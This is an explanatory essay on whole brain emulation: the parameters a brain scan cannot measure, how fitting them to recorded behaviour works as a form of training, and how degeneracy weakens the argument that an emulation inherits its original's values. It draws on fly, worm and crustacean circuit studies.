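# Fitting a Brain Emulation's Unmeasured Parameters to Behaviour as a Form of Training

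## What a brain scan leaves unmeasured

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has achieved it for any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical case in a 2008 roadmap, and the basic plan has changed little since. A laboratory preserves a brain chemically, slices it, and images the slices finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal. Slicing destroys the brain, so the scan can happen only after death. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, link them according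 to the map, and run them on a computer, ideally with a simulated body to supply sensation and carry out movement.

Most of the interest in brain emulation is scientific and medical, but some comes from people worried about advanced AI, who hope that a mind copied from a person would have that person's values. A practical difficulty with this hope is that a scan does not supply every number the emulation's equations need.

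*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the original system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

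### From a wiring map to a running model

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models in use, shows what the equations require. It tracks a single quantity, the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

τ · dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + input

The bracketed term pulls the voltage V back towards its resting value, and the input term adds the effect of signals from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires, signals every cell it contacts, and resets. V changes from moment to moment, but the model's parameters need values before it can run. These include the time constant τ (which reflects how leaky the membrane is), the resting voltage, the threshold and the strength of each synapse.

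More realistic models divide the cell into compartments and give each its own set of ion channels, the pores that let charge through the membrane. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates that a single detailed neuron has about 50,000 parameters. At that level of detail, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ parameters.

A connectome supplies a good part of what these models need. It gives the wiring, the number of synapses between each pair of cells, the size of each synapse, and the shape of the branches that carry the signals. Much of the rest is chemistry or change over time, and a standard electron microscope image shows little of either.

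A brain scan does not measure receptor densities. At a synapse, one cell releases a transmitter that binds to receptor proteins on the receiving cell. Two synapses of the same size can behave differently if they carry different receptors. NMDA receptors pass much current only when the receiving cell's voltage is already raised, while AMPA receptors do not have this requirement. The image alone does not show how much of each type a synapse contains, so a modeller cannot tell a synapse that works by itself from one that depends on other inputs arriving at the same time.

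A brain scan also leaves membrane properties unmeasured. OpenWorm, a community project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, has had the animal's wiring diagram from the start, but direct electrical recordings exist for only a small subset of its ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project therefore had to estimate values from related channels in other organisms. A later model, BAAIWorm, has 136 neurons. Its builders checked five representative neurons against recordings and derived the parameters of the rest by grouping cells of similar function.

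Neuromodulation is the slower chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond, often at a distance and between cells with no synapse connecting them. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of signalling molecule. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the signal spread across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signal flow often differed from what the anatomy predicted because some of the signalling bypassed the synapses, so even a perfect wiring diagram would not have revealed it.

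A brain scan also doesn't measure plasticity rules, which determine how neurons and synapses change with experience. For example, a male fruit fly forms a memory of being rejected by a female. A connectome of that fly would show its synapses as they were at death, including traces of past learning, but not how much another rejection would change them. An emulation with the wrong rules might start out like the original but then learn differently.

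Some of these gaps are specific to electron microscopy. Newer methods swell the tissue and stain selected proteins, which could recover much of the missing information about receptors. As of late 2025, nobody had produced a whole connectome with such labels, and even a stained image shows a synapse at only a single moment.

### Measuring, inferring and fitting

Modellers can fill a gap by measuring the missing value, by inferring it from structure, or by fitting it to output.

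The most direct way to obtain the missing parameters is to measure them. In a patch-clamp recording, an experimenter seals a glass pipette onto a cell and measures the cell's electrical properties. The method is precise but slow, and it reaches only one or a few cells at a time. Most of this work uses slices or cultures instead of living brains.

Inference uses something the scan shows to predict something it does not. In 2021, for example, Holler and colleagues combined electron microscopy with electrical recordings from slices of mouse somatosensory cortex, the region that handles touch, and found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. If that relation held everywhere, a scan would yield trillions of synaptic strengths without further measurement. The evidence so far covers one property in one region of one species, and Schons says it is unclear how well such predictions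 carry over to other regions, individuals or species. A parameter counts here as measured if its value comes from the brain itself, whether read directly or inferred from measured structure.

To fit a model, the modeller picks a target, such as a recorded firing rate, runs the model, and adjusts the unknown values until the output matches the target. A loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the target. If a real neuron fires 12 times a second and its model fires 9 times, the gap is 3, and a common loss squares such gaps and adds them up over all the cells. Training means repeatedly adjusting a system's parameters to lower a loss. A language model, for instance, starts with random parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them slightly each time the model's prediction of the next word differs from the actual text.

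A single model often combines all of these methods. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated over 127,000 neurons of the fruit fly's brain, with the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i set, in essence, by

w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

The synapse count n_ij came from the connectome. The sign s_j, which makes a neuron excite or inhibit its targets, came from predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases. Membrane constants came from earlier modelling and recordings in flies. The team fitted the remaining parameter, W, a single scale factor for the whole brain, so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 Hz made a motor neuron for feeding fire at about 80% of its maximum. The finished model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, which is strong evidence that wiring plus one fitted number can predict much of the behaviour of circuits for feeding and grooming.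 The model leaves out learning and direct electrical junctions between cells. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and dopamine is treated as purely excitatory.

Human models depend far more heavily on fitting, and at a much coarser scale. 张 (2026), in *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, reports that an international team built personal "digital twin brains" for 6,986 people aged 18 to 100. Each twin consists of 90 connected brain regions, with no individual neurons. The team adjusted the parameters until the simulated scanner signal matched the person's real resting signal as closely as possible, then used the fitted model to estimate quantities such as the balance between excitation and inhibition. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a larger project planned at Stanford, to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists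 will collect over five years, and notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

The digital twins illustrate two more terms, though they are not emulations and their makers do not present them as such. The match between simulated and real scanner signals is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want, here a correct account of the person's brain. Every recording used for the fit came from a person at rest, so a twin that has to predict the effect of a drug, or of ten more years of ageing, is out of distribution, meaning that it is running in conditions unlike those in the fitting data. The team has not yet tested whether the twins can predict how individuals change over time or after treatment.

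### How much data is missing

The best data for fitting a detailed model would be recordings of every neuron in an individual's brain, made before that same brain is imaged under a microscope. The table shows the state of the field as of late 2025, with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
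| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 50% | about ten complete |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 1% | complete, male and female |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | one cubic millimetre |
| Human | 86 billion | close to 0% | one cubic millimetre |

These percentages overstate how much the recordings capture. The recordings with the widest coverage usually sample each cell between 1 and 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many types of neuron. They last minutes or hours, and the animal often cannot move its head. Recordings and wiring from the same individual are exceptionally rare. Even with activity data, Zanichelli and colleagues warn, passively observing a brain often does not determine the parameters.

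Even the worm, the easiest case, is still far from fully modelled. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on pooled recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. Their scaling estimate is that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Pooling is also a problem because as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

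Mouse brain tissue scatters light, which limits cell-by-cell imaging to the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The report concludes that no foreseeable instrument will record all of a mouse brain's neural dynamics, so an emulation will have to derive them from the brain's structure and molecules.

The constraints are even tighter in humans. The genetic engineering behind optical recording is not an option, so single-cell data come from electrodes in patients, many of them undergoing surgery. One study isolated 596 neurons across eight patients, at most about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Whole-brain scanners such as functional MRI track blood oxygen and blur together tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues call full single-neuron recording of the human brain "permanently out of reach" in one passage, but elsewhere say only that it will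 likely remain so. The softer wording seems safer for a forecast about technology. Still, the obstacles they cite are physical and ethical, and more money would not remove them, since enough electrodes to cover a brain would ruin the tissue.

If modellers cannot record a person's neurons one by one, they cannot fit each model neuron to its own recorded activity. They would have to infer parameters from structure, which is the route the report favours, or fit them to coarser data, such as brain scans and the much more plentiful records of what the person said and did. The report cautions that checking an emulation against behaviour alone cannot confirm that it replicates the underlying mechanisms.

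### Why a copy might be safe

The hope is that a faithful emulation would keep the original person's values, because those values, and the way the person extends them to unforeseen cases, arise from how their brain works. No one knows how to write those values down in full, and developers who train an AI system towards good behaviour can check it only in the situations they think to test. An emulation that reproduced the brain's causal workings would avoid both problems, because it would also reproduce the person's dispositions, including those for untested situations. People who had known the original for years would have a fair idea of what to expect. The emulation would also reproduce the original's faults, so the argument supports emulating only trustworthy people.

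Schons, project lead of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, was first drawn to brain emulation by the hope that it could make AI safer for humans to live with. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he recalls thinking that AI models might act more in line with human values if they could adopt thought and behaviour directly from human brains. The report lists a version of this hope among the motives for the field. Schons says he is now less certain because of the speed of AI development.

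The argument depends on the emulation being a copy of a particular brain, so that values carry over because the brain's workings do. We have reason to think this holds for a measured parameter, since the number came from that brain. But Schons himself expects the first emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to combine data from many individuals. A generic emulation might well resemble people in general, but it would have no particular original whose character could give us reason to trust it.

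Fitted parameters weaken the copy in a different way, even when all the data come from one person. Modellers choose a fitted value because it makes the output match, but another value might have matched as well. How much this matters depends on how many parameters they have to fit, and to what. The fly model has millions of measured connections and one fitted scale factor, while the diary model's parameters all come from training on text. A human emulation would fall somewhere between them. The more of it that modellers had to fit to behaviour, the more their confidence that it would behave well in new situations would rest on the kind of evidence that developers have for an AI system they trained.

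## How behavioural fitting works and why it counts as training

Behavioural fitting means adjusting an emulation's unmeasured parameters until the emulation behaves like its original. An invented example shows the procedure at its simplest. While a person was alive, psychologists gave them the Stroop test, in which the participant sees a colour word such as "red" and has to name the colour of the ink. The person took 620 milliseconds on average when word and ink matched, and 740 when they clashed. After the person's death a laboratory scanned the brain and built an emulation, but the scan did not show how strongly certain inhibitory synapses suppress the habit of reading the word. The modellers proceed as follows:

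1. They fix every parameter that they could measure.
2. They guess a value for the strength of the inhibition.
3. They give the emulation the Stroop test.
4. They compare its times with the person's.
5. They change the guess and repeat the test until the times match closely.

With the first guess, the emulation takes 600 and 800 milliseconds. It misses by 20 and 60, so the average squared error is (400 + 3,600) / 2 = 2,000. With stronger inhibition it takes 610 and 750, and the error falls to 100. The modellers keep the stronger value and continue fitting from there.

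In general, they are looking for

û = argmin over u of (1/N) · Σᵢ d( f(xᵢ; m, u), yᵢ )

where

- xᵢ is the input in situation i, such as one type of Stroop card;
- yᵢ is what the original did in that situation;
- m stands for the measured parameters, which stay fixed;
- u stands for the unmeasured parameters, which the modellers may change;
- f is the emulation itself, so f(xᵢ; m, u) is what it does when it receives xᵢ and runs with those parameters;
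- d is a number for how far apart two pieces of behaviour are, here the squared difference in milliseconds;
- Σᵢ adds up these distances over all N situations, and dividing by N gives the average, which is the loss;
- "argmin over u" means the value of u that makes the loss smallest, and û is the name for that value.

In the Stroop example, u is a single number and N is 2. A human emulation might have billions of unmeasured values, and its builders would need far more recorded behaviour to fit them.

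Choosing what to record is itself hard. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a broad battery of tests. Some measure the simulated neurons' activity, such as how often they fire and how closely they synchronise. Others are standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and social understanding, along with questions about the original's personal memories. They define fidelity as how well the emulation's behaviour corresponds to the original's, and describe choosing the parameters as a high-dimensional optimisation problem. The aim is to match the original's scores, even the bad ones, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

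Linssen and Koene also expect a person's desires and goals to shift after the person leaves their biological body, and give this as a reason to test an emulation directly after uploading. This shift also complicates fitting, because a modeller who kept adjusting the emulation to match recordings from the person's life might be removing changes that the real person would also have gone through.

A model can be fitted to more than outward behaviour. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, describes emulation in *The inverse problem in brain emulation* as a search for a model whose predictions match observations of the brain. These observations are external if the goal is purely behavioural, but modellers who also want to reproduce the person's experience have to consider internal structure and states as well. Recordings of internal activity constrain the fit further, but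 in a human they would cover very few neurons.

### Ways to search for the parameters

The formula defines what the modellers want but not how to find it. With more than a handful of parameters, they cannot try every combination, so they need a search method.

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss. Software calculates how much the loss L would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it:

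u_new = u_old − η · ∂L/∂u

Here ∂L/∂u is the slope and η sets the size of the step. Developers train almost all large neural networks this way. The method needs a simulator that can calculate slopes, and neuroscientists now have several. *Identifying multi-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models with high-density extracellular voltage recordings* (2025) uses one of these, Jaxley, which can simulate neurons with many compartments and detailed ion channels.

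Slopes are less helpful where a tiny change in a parameter has a sudden effect, such as making a model neuron reach its threshold and fire. An evolutionary search doesn't need slopes. The modeller runs a population of emulations with different parameters, discards those that match the original worst, and makes altered copies of the rest. After many generations, the remaining emulations match well, although nobody has worked out why any particular parameter value helps.

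Reinforcement learning suits behaviour that takes many steps, such as a conversation. The emulation acts, a scoring program rewards it according to how closely the whole performance resembles the original's, and an algorithm changes the parameters to make high rewards more likely. A project could instead reward the emulation for doing a task well, in which case the loss would no longer depend on the original's behaviour.

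Simulation-based inference looks for the full range of parameter settings that could have produced the data. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) built a tool for this in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*. The modeller first states which parameter values are plausible, then runs the model with many settings drawn from that range. A separate neural network learns to infer the settings from the simulated output. Given real data, this network returns a probability for each possible setting. In one test, the team used a general eight-parameter model of potassium channels that can represent 350 published channel models. The network estimated the eight values from 55 features of a channel's response. Once trained, it could process a new channel in a single pass, whereas older methods had to start a new search each time.

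The "training" in that paper's title refers to the helper network, and nobody adjusts the neuron model step by step. But a setting still gets a high probability because simulations that use it produce output like the data, and because it was plausible to begin with. The plausibility requirement lets modellers use biological knowledge to rule out settings that would match the data for the wrong reasons. They can add it to the other methods by restricting the search to values that biologists have found in real neurons.

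Many modellers still tune parameters by hand, which Gonçalves and colleagues describe as often laborious and subjective trial and error. An engineer might notice that an emulation answers too slowly, shorten a time constant, and listen again. Even if the engineer never writes down a loss function, their sense of what sounds right serves as one.

These methods differ greatly in speed and in how many parameters they can handle. The differences matter less for the safety argument, since in every case the modeller keeps a value because of the output it produces. For example, a fitted synapse has its particular strength because the emulation behaved more like the original with that value than with the others tried.

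### The same loop in a language model

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is a special case of the formula above. Here xᵢ is a passage of text, yᵢ is the word that comes next, u is all of the model's parameters, and m is empty. The function d is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave that word a 50% chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance.

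An emulation's builders could apply the same loss to transcripts of the person's speech. They would have to estimate p by running the emulation many times, because a simulated brain produces words but not their probabilities.

| | Behavioural fitting of an emulation | Language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Neuron equations and measured parameters, including the wiring | The network's design, such as its number of layers |
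| Free | The unmeasured parameters | All the connection strengths in the network |
| Starting point | Typical biological values, or guesses | Random numbers |
| Target | What one person did | What a great many people wrote |
| Loss | Distance from the person's behaviour | −log p for the next word |
| Search | Any of the methods above | Gradient descent |

If training means repeatedly adjusting a system's parameters to lower a loss, then behavioural fitting is training. One could object that this is true only because the definition is broad, since it also covers fitting a straight line to data points, which raises no concern about instilling values.

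The reply is fair, but the comparison leaves out how much information about a person is present before training, as the table shows. A language model's design contains no information about any particular person, so any such information in the finished model must have come from training. But an emulation's wiring may hold much of a person's memory and character before any fitting starts. Two projects could therefore run the same procedure and have very different grounds for trusting the result.

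The comparison does hold for the fitted part of the emulation. For that part, modellers, like a language model's developers, know only that the system gave the right output in the recorded cases.

### Why the training is easy to overlook

People who work on emulation rarely describe fitting as training a mind. Zanichelli and colleagues write about parameters "tuned to reproduce" recorded activity. Carboncopies prefers "system identification", an engineering term for working out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. Other modellers call it calibration. Christian Larsen, who works at Netholabs on large datasets of brain activity and behaviour, says such datasets are essential for "parameterizing and constraining emulations". Larsen adds that they could also help build foundation models, large AI models trained on broad collections of data.

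These are ordinary technical terms, and there is no sign that anyone chose them to hide something. Some specialists do speak of training. The title of Deistler and colleagues' 2025 paper on Jaxley, cited in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026), includes the phrase "large-scale training of detailed biophysical models". The code for *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent* (2024) has "backprop" in its name, after backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates slopes when developers train neural networks. But someone who hears only that a laboratory scanned a brain and calibrated the model could easily miss the connection to training.

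Training can also happen without anyone adjusting the finished emulation. Suppose a laboratory builds 20 versions, tests each one, and releases the version that most resembles the original. The laboratory has then selected a version by its behaviour, as an evolutionary search would. This selection pressure is weak, because picking one version out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the original, whereas gradient descent can draw on thousands of details at every step. An engineer who studies why each version failed before building the next would use an intermediate amount of information.

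Selection of this sort can also determine settings that aren't part of the brain, such as the length of the simulation's time steps, the precision of its stored numbers, and the number of compartments each neuron is divided into. Linssen and Koene recommend using functional tests to guide such choices, which is sensible because too long a time step can make simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony. But a team that tries several combinations and keeps the most lifelike one may end up with one in which two errors happen to cancel out.

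Validation can turn into training as well. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a loop of modelling and testing in which a mismatch between the emulation and the original points to something missing. They want the mismatch to direct new experiments. A team short of time or money could instead adjust the free parameters until the mismatch disappeared. Either response improves the score, but only the experiment replaces a guess with a value measured in a brain. After the adjustment, the test that exposed the problem is also no longer independent evidence, because the team has fitted the emulation to it.

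A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For an emulation it might say that the original was a trustworthy person, that the emulation is a copy of that person's brain, and that the emulation is therefore trustworthy. A reviewer could check the person's character and the quality of the scan without ever asking where the remaining parameters came from. Existing standards would not prompt the question. The scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to define a minimal brain emulation grades models on seven dimensions:

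- accuracy of the wiring
- share of neurons included
- variety of cell types
- plasticity
- detail of the neuron models
- neuromodulation
- time resolution

A model could do well on all seven even if its builders had fitted its plasticity rules and most of its membrane properties to behaviour. The scale is meant to distinguish emulations from simulations, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate matter. But they measure faithfulness by how well a model's predictions match the biological original, and fitting improves that match.

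### The gap-filling argument

Some opponents of brain emulation research have developed these points into an argument against filling gaps with machine learning. It has four premises:

1. Some of the mechanisms that make a brain work will resist measurement, especially slow ones such as changes in gene activity or in the shape of neurons.
2. Emulation projects will fill these gaps by training on overall function, using behaviour, coarse brain recordings or success at tasks.
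3. The reason to trust an emulation is that it runs the same algorithms as a human brain.
4. Training on function tends to find mechanisms that work, whether or not they are the human ones.

It follows that every gap filled in this way weakens the reason to trust the emulation, even while the emulation becomes more capable.

This argument is part of a wider case against emulation research, which holds that partial emulations would help AI developers build dangerous systems long before anyone completed a faithful human copy. A reader can accept the narrower argument and reject the wider case, because the narrower argument concerns only what a finished emulation would be like. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the safety case for emulation weak for other reasons: emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and people and language models may offer a cheaper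 way to learn about human values.

Present-day neuroscience supports the premise about measurement. The best evidence that function can be read from structure is the link between a synapse's size and its strength, which is a fast electrical property. No comparable result exists for the slow processes that change a neuron over hours or days.

It is less certain that projects will respond by training on overall function. Zanichelli and colleagues instead favour learning how structure and molecules predict function in small animals, then applying the result to larger brains. This also involves training a statistical model, but the model would predict the properties of individual cells, and experimenters could check its predictions on cells left out of the training data. Behavioural fitting offers no such check on the individual values. A project would presumably turn to behavioural fitting where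 the structural approach had failed, which may be where the biology is least understood.

The premise about trust nearly restates why emulation seemed safer. A developer could give up that premise and rely on extensive testing instead, but developers of other AI systems already do that, so the emulation would lose the advantage its supporters claim.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, which covers two situations. In one, a team rewards an unfinished emulation for being useful, which is easy to score and can be profitable. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that Flourish raised $500 million to reverse-engineer real neurons and build AI that runs on about as much power as a laptop. Flourish is not trying to copy a person, but its funding shows how much investors will pay for brain-like mechanisms that perform well. If an emulation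 project trained for performance, the loss would not favour the original's way of thinking over any other that solved the problem, and the premise would be hard to deny.

In the other situation, which is behavioural fitting proper, a team fits the emulation to the original's recorded behaviour. The premise is weaker here. If the equations are accurate, the brain's true parameter values will match that behaviour about as well as any values can, so the search may find them. But other values may match equally well, in which case the loss can't be used to identify the true ones. If the equations leave out a mechanism, the true values may even match worse than false ones that happen to compensate for the omission.

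Fitting unmeasured parameters to behaviour can make the copy more accurate. In the fly-brain model by Shiu and colleagues, fitting one number to a single feeding response made the model more accurate well beyond that response. The strongest form of the argument, that filling gaps with machine learning adds capability but little or no accuracy, is therefore too broad.

### How much the fit decides

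One could also use the fly model to object to calling fitting "training". The team set one scale factor, while the wiring determined which neurons responded to sugar and which muscles they moved, so it would be odd to say that the team had trained the fly's feeding circuit.

The objection is right about the fly. Adjusting the scale factor meets the definition of training, but a single number could not have stored the right answers to more than a hundred experiments, so the connectome must have supplied nearly all of them. This does not show that fitting is harmless in general. The worry grows with the share of the behaviour-relevant structure that modellers fit.

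Counting the fitted parameters gives only a rough idea of that share, because a single parameter might affect what a person says or does far more than thousands of ion-channel values do. Linssen and Koene mention the COMT gene, which codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of this gene is associated with better working memory. One badly fitted dopamine parameter could make an emulation differ from its original in a way that a thousand errors elsewhere would not.

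A better measure is how much of the emulation's behaviour the measured parameters leave open. In principle, modellers could run the emulation with every setting of u that is biologically plausible given m, in the situations that matter for safety. If it behaved the same way every time, the measurements would already have settled its behaviour, and the choice of setting would hardly matter. If it kept its promises under some settings and broke them under others, its honesty would depend on the fit. The same fitting procedure can therefore have little effect on behaviour in one model and determine it in another. Nobody can carry out this test for a human brain today, and even a worm would have far too many settings to try them all.

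The planned Stanford model of the human brain would sit near the fully fitted end. According to The Transmitter, the team intends to train an AI foundation model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. The data will come from magnetic resonance imaging and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Neither method traces individual synapses, so training would have to supply most of what a connectome gives an emulation. The model would be fitted to brain activity, which is closer to the mechanism than behaviour is, but it would still be a learned approximation of human brains rather than a copy of one.

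A human emulation with complete wiring and well-measured synapses would be much safer by a count of fitted parameters. If its builders had to fit the plasticity rules, they might fit only a few dozen numbers, since one rule can govern a whole class of synapses. The emulation would owe almost everything to the scan on its first day, but the fitted numbers would shape everything it learned afterwards.

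## Why the same behaviour fits many different parameter settings

Behavioural fitting searches for the parameter setting with the smallest loss, but many settings can share that smallest value. Identifiability is whether the available data single out one setting, and degeneracy is when different settings give the same output. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) gives the example of the genetic code, where several codons (three-letter stretches of DNA) stand for the same amino acid. Someone who knows only the amino acid cannot work out which codon produced it. Similarly, a modeller who knows only what a person said and did cannot work out which synaptic and membrane parameters produced that behaviour.

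### A neuron with more than one right answer

Two unknown parameters are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model neuron's voltage V, measured from its resting level, obeys

C · dV/dt = −gV + wr

Here r is the firing rate of the input, w is the strength of the synapse, g is the leakiness of the membrane, and C is the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it stores per unit of voltage. The modellers know C but not w or g. If the input is steady, the voltage settles where the two terms on the right cancel:

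V = (w/g) · r

A neuron with synaptic strength w = 2 and membrane leak g = 1 settles at 2r when given a steady input r. So does a neuron with w = 20 and g = 10, because the stronger synapse makes up for the leakier membrane. An experimenter could record the settled response to a million steady inputs and learn only the ratio w/g.

The two neurons differ in speed. The time constant is τ = C/g, so if C gives the first neuron a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the second has one of 1 millisecond. When the input rises and falls f times a second, the voltage follows it, and the gain is the size of the voltage swing divided by the size of the input swing:

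gain = (w/g) / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

| Input | Gain with w = 2, g = 1 | Gain with w = 20, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 Hz | 1.996 | 2.000 |
| 10 Hz | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 100 Hz | 0.31 | 1.69 |

At 100 Hz the second neuron responds more than five times as strongly as the first, so a recording at that frequency would separate them easily. At 1 Hz the difference is 0.2%, and noise would probably hide it. Statisticians call parameters structurally unidentifiable if even perfect data of the planned kind could not separate them, as is the case for w and g with steady inputs. With noisy recordings at 1 Hz the parameters are practically unidentifiable because, though the information exists, extracting it would take a huge number of repetitions.

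Gradient descent still returns a single answer, with no sign that others would fit as well. Suppose the real neuron has w/g = 2 and the modellers fit to steady inputs, taking small steps. Starting from w = g = 1, they end at about w = 1.26 and g = 0.63. Starting from w = g = 10, they end at about w = 12.6 and g = 6.3. Multiplying w and g by the same factor doesn't change the loss, so the recordings determine only their ratio, and their overall size depends on the modellers' first guess. Both answers match the recordings perfectly, but their gains at 100 Hz are 0.20 and 1.42.

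### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Real circuits have the same property. In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls stomach movements. Part of it, the pyloric circuit, produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. The circuit is useful for studying degeneracy because it is small, its connections are well known, and its output is easy to recognise.

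Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified pyloric circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, starting from zero, and drew each neuron from a pool of five or six versions with different densities of ion channels. They ran all 20,250,000 possible circuits, and about 4 million (20%) produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, they used recordings from 99 lobsters to set acceptable ranges for 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) fell within all 15 ranges.

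The circuits that passed had little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of the neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested. The rhythm closely constrained only the seventh, a synapse between two of the follower neurons, which was almost always weak, as it is in the animal.

Lobsters vary, so the test accepted cycle lengths from about 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, and circuits with quite different rhythms could pass. To check whether this leniency explained the wide range of parameter settings, the team picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each one on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and within these groups most synapses still varied over the full range. The degeneracy also appears in real animals. Experimenters who record from the same identifiable neuron in different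 animals find severalfold differences in the density of its ion channels.

Gonçalves and colleagues later searched a version of this circuit with 31 free parameters, 24 for the membranes and 7 for the synapses, for settings that reproduced 18 features of a recording from a single crab. Trying every combination of five values per parameter would have taken about 4.65 × 10²¹ simulations, so they used simulation-based inference, which took 18.5 million. They found widely separated settings that gave almost the same rhythm, and traced a continuous path between two of them along which the rhythm hardly changed. But when they moved off the path in the most sensitive direction by only 1/27 of its length, the rhythm broke down.

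Each parameter can take a wide range of values, but the parameters compensate for one another, so a value that works in one circuit may fail in another. When the team fixed all but one or two parameters, the remaining ones had to lie in a narrow range. When they instead drew each parameter separately from its own range of good values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

This is a problem for anyone who fills gaps with averages from other brains. Bernard imagines an imprecise machine that finds square roots of 4. Its answers cluster around 2 and −2, but their average is close to 0, which is not a square root of 4. A generic emulation that averaged membrane properties across many people could fail in the same way, even if each person's own set of values worked.

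Gonçalves and colleagues also showed how easily a modeller could miss the degeneracy. They fitted an eight-parameter model of a single neuron using both their own method and an evolutionary search. The best settings from the evolutionary search matched the data just as well but came from small regions of the space of good settings. A modeller who saw only those settings might think the data had identified the parameters much more precisely than they had. When the team fitted the model to the number of spikes alone, it fired the right number of spikes at the wrong times. Adding more features to the target narrowed the range of settings and brought the rest of the voltage trace closer to the original.

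### Sloppy models

There are many intermediate cases between a parameter that the data determine and one that they leave completely open. In a "sloppy" model, the data fix a few combinations of parameters tightly and leave the rest loosely constrained. In the two-parameter neuron with slow inputs, the ratio w/g is the tight, or "stiff", combination. Increasing w and g together hardly affects the fit, so it is a sloppy direction.

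The curvature of the loss around the best fit gives a measure of this. If L is the loss and û is the best setting, then for small changes

L(û + δ) ≈ L(û) + ½ · Σₖ λₖ δₖ²

where δₖ is the distance moved in direction k and λₖ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Each direction is a combination of parameters, and distances are proportional changes, so doubling a small parameter counts as much as doubling a large one. A large λₖ makes a direction stiff and a small one makes it sloppy. For a given rise in the loss, a modeller can move a distance proportional to 1/√λₖ.

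In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues calculated these curvatures for 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, cell division and the daily clock. All 17 were sloppy, and in all but one the largest curvature was more than a million times the smallest, so the region of good fits was over a thousand times as long in its loosest direction as in its tightest. The curvatures were spread fairly evenly between the extremes, with no obvious cutoff below which a modeller could ignore the remaining parameter combinations. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. Even with 100 times as many data points as parameters, each accurate to 10%, most of the models would have had many parameters uncertain by more than 100%.

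*Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron's ion channels by their combined effect on the voltage at three speeds: fast, slow and very slow. These three values, taken at the voltage where the neuron is about to fire, capture most of its spontaneous activity. Channels that act at the same speed can partly replace each other, so infinitely many sets of channel densities are compatible with the same spike times. Given a spike recording, the team's software produces a population of matching models with different channel densities within milliseconds.

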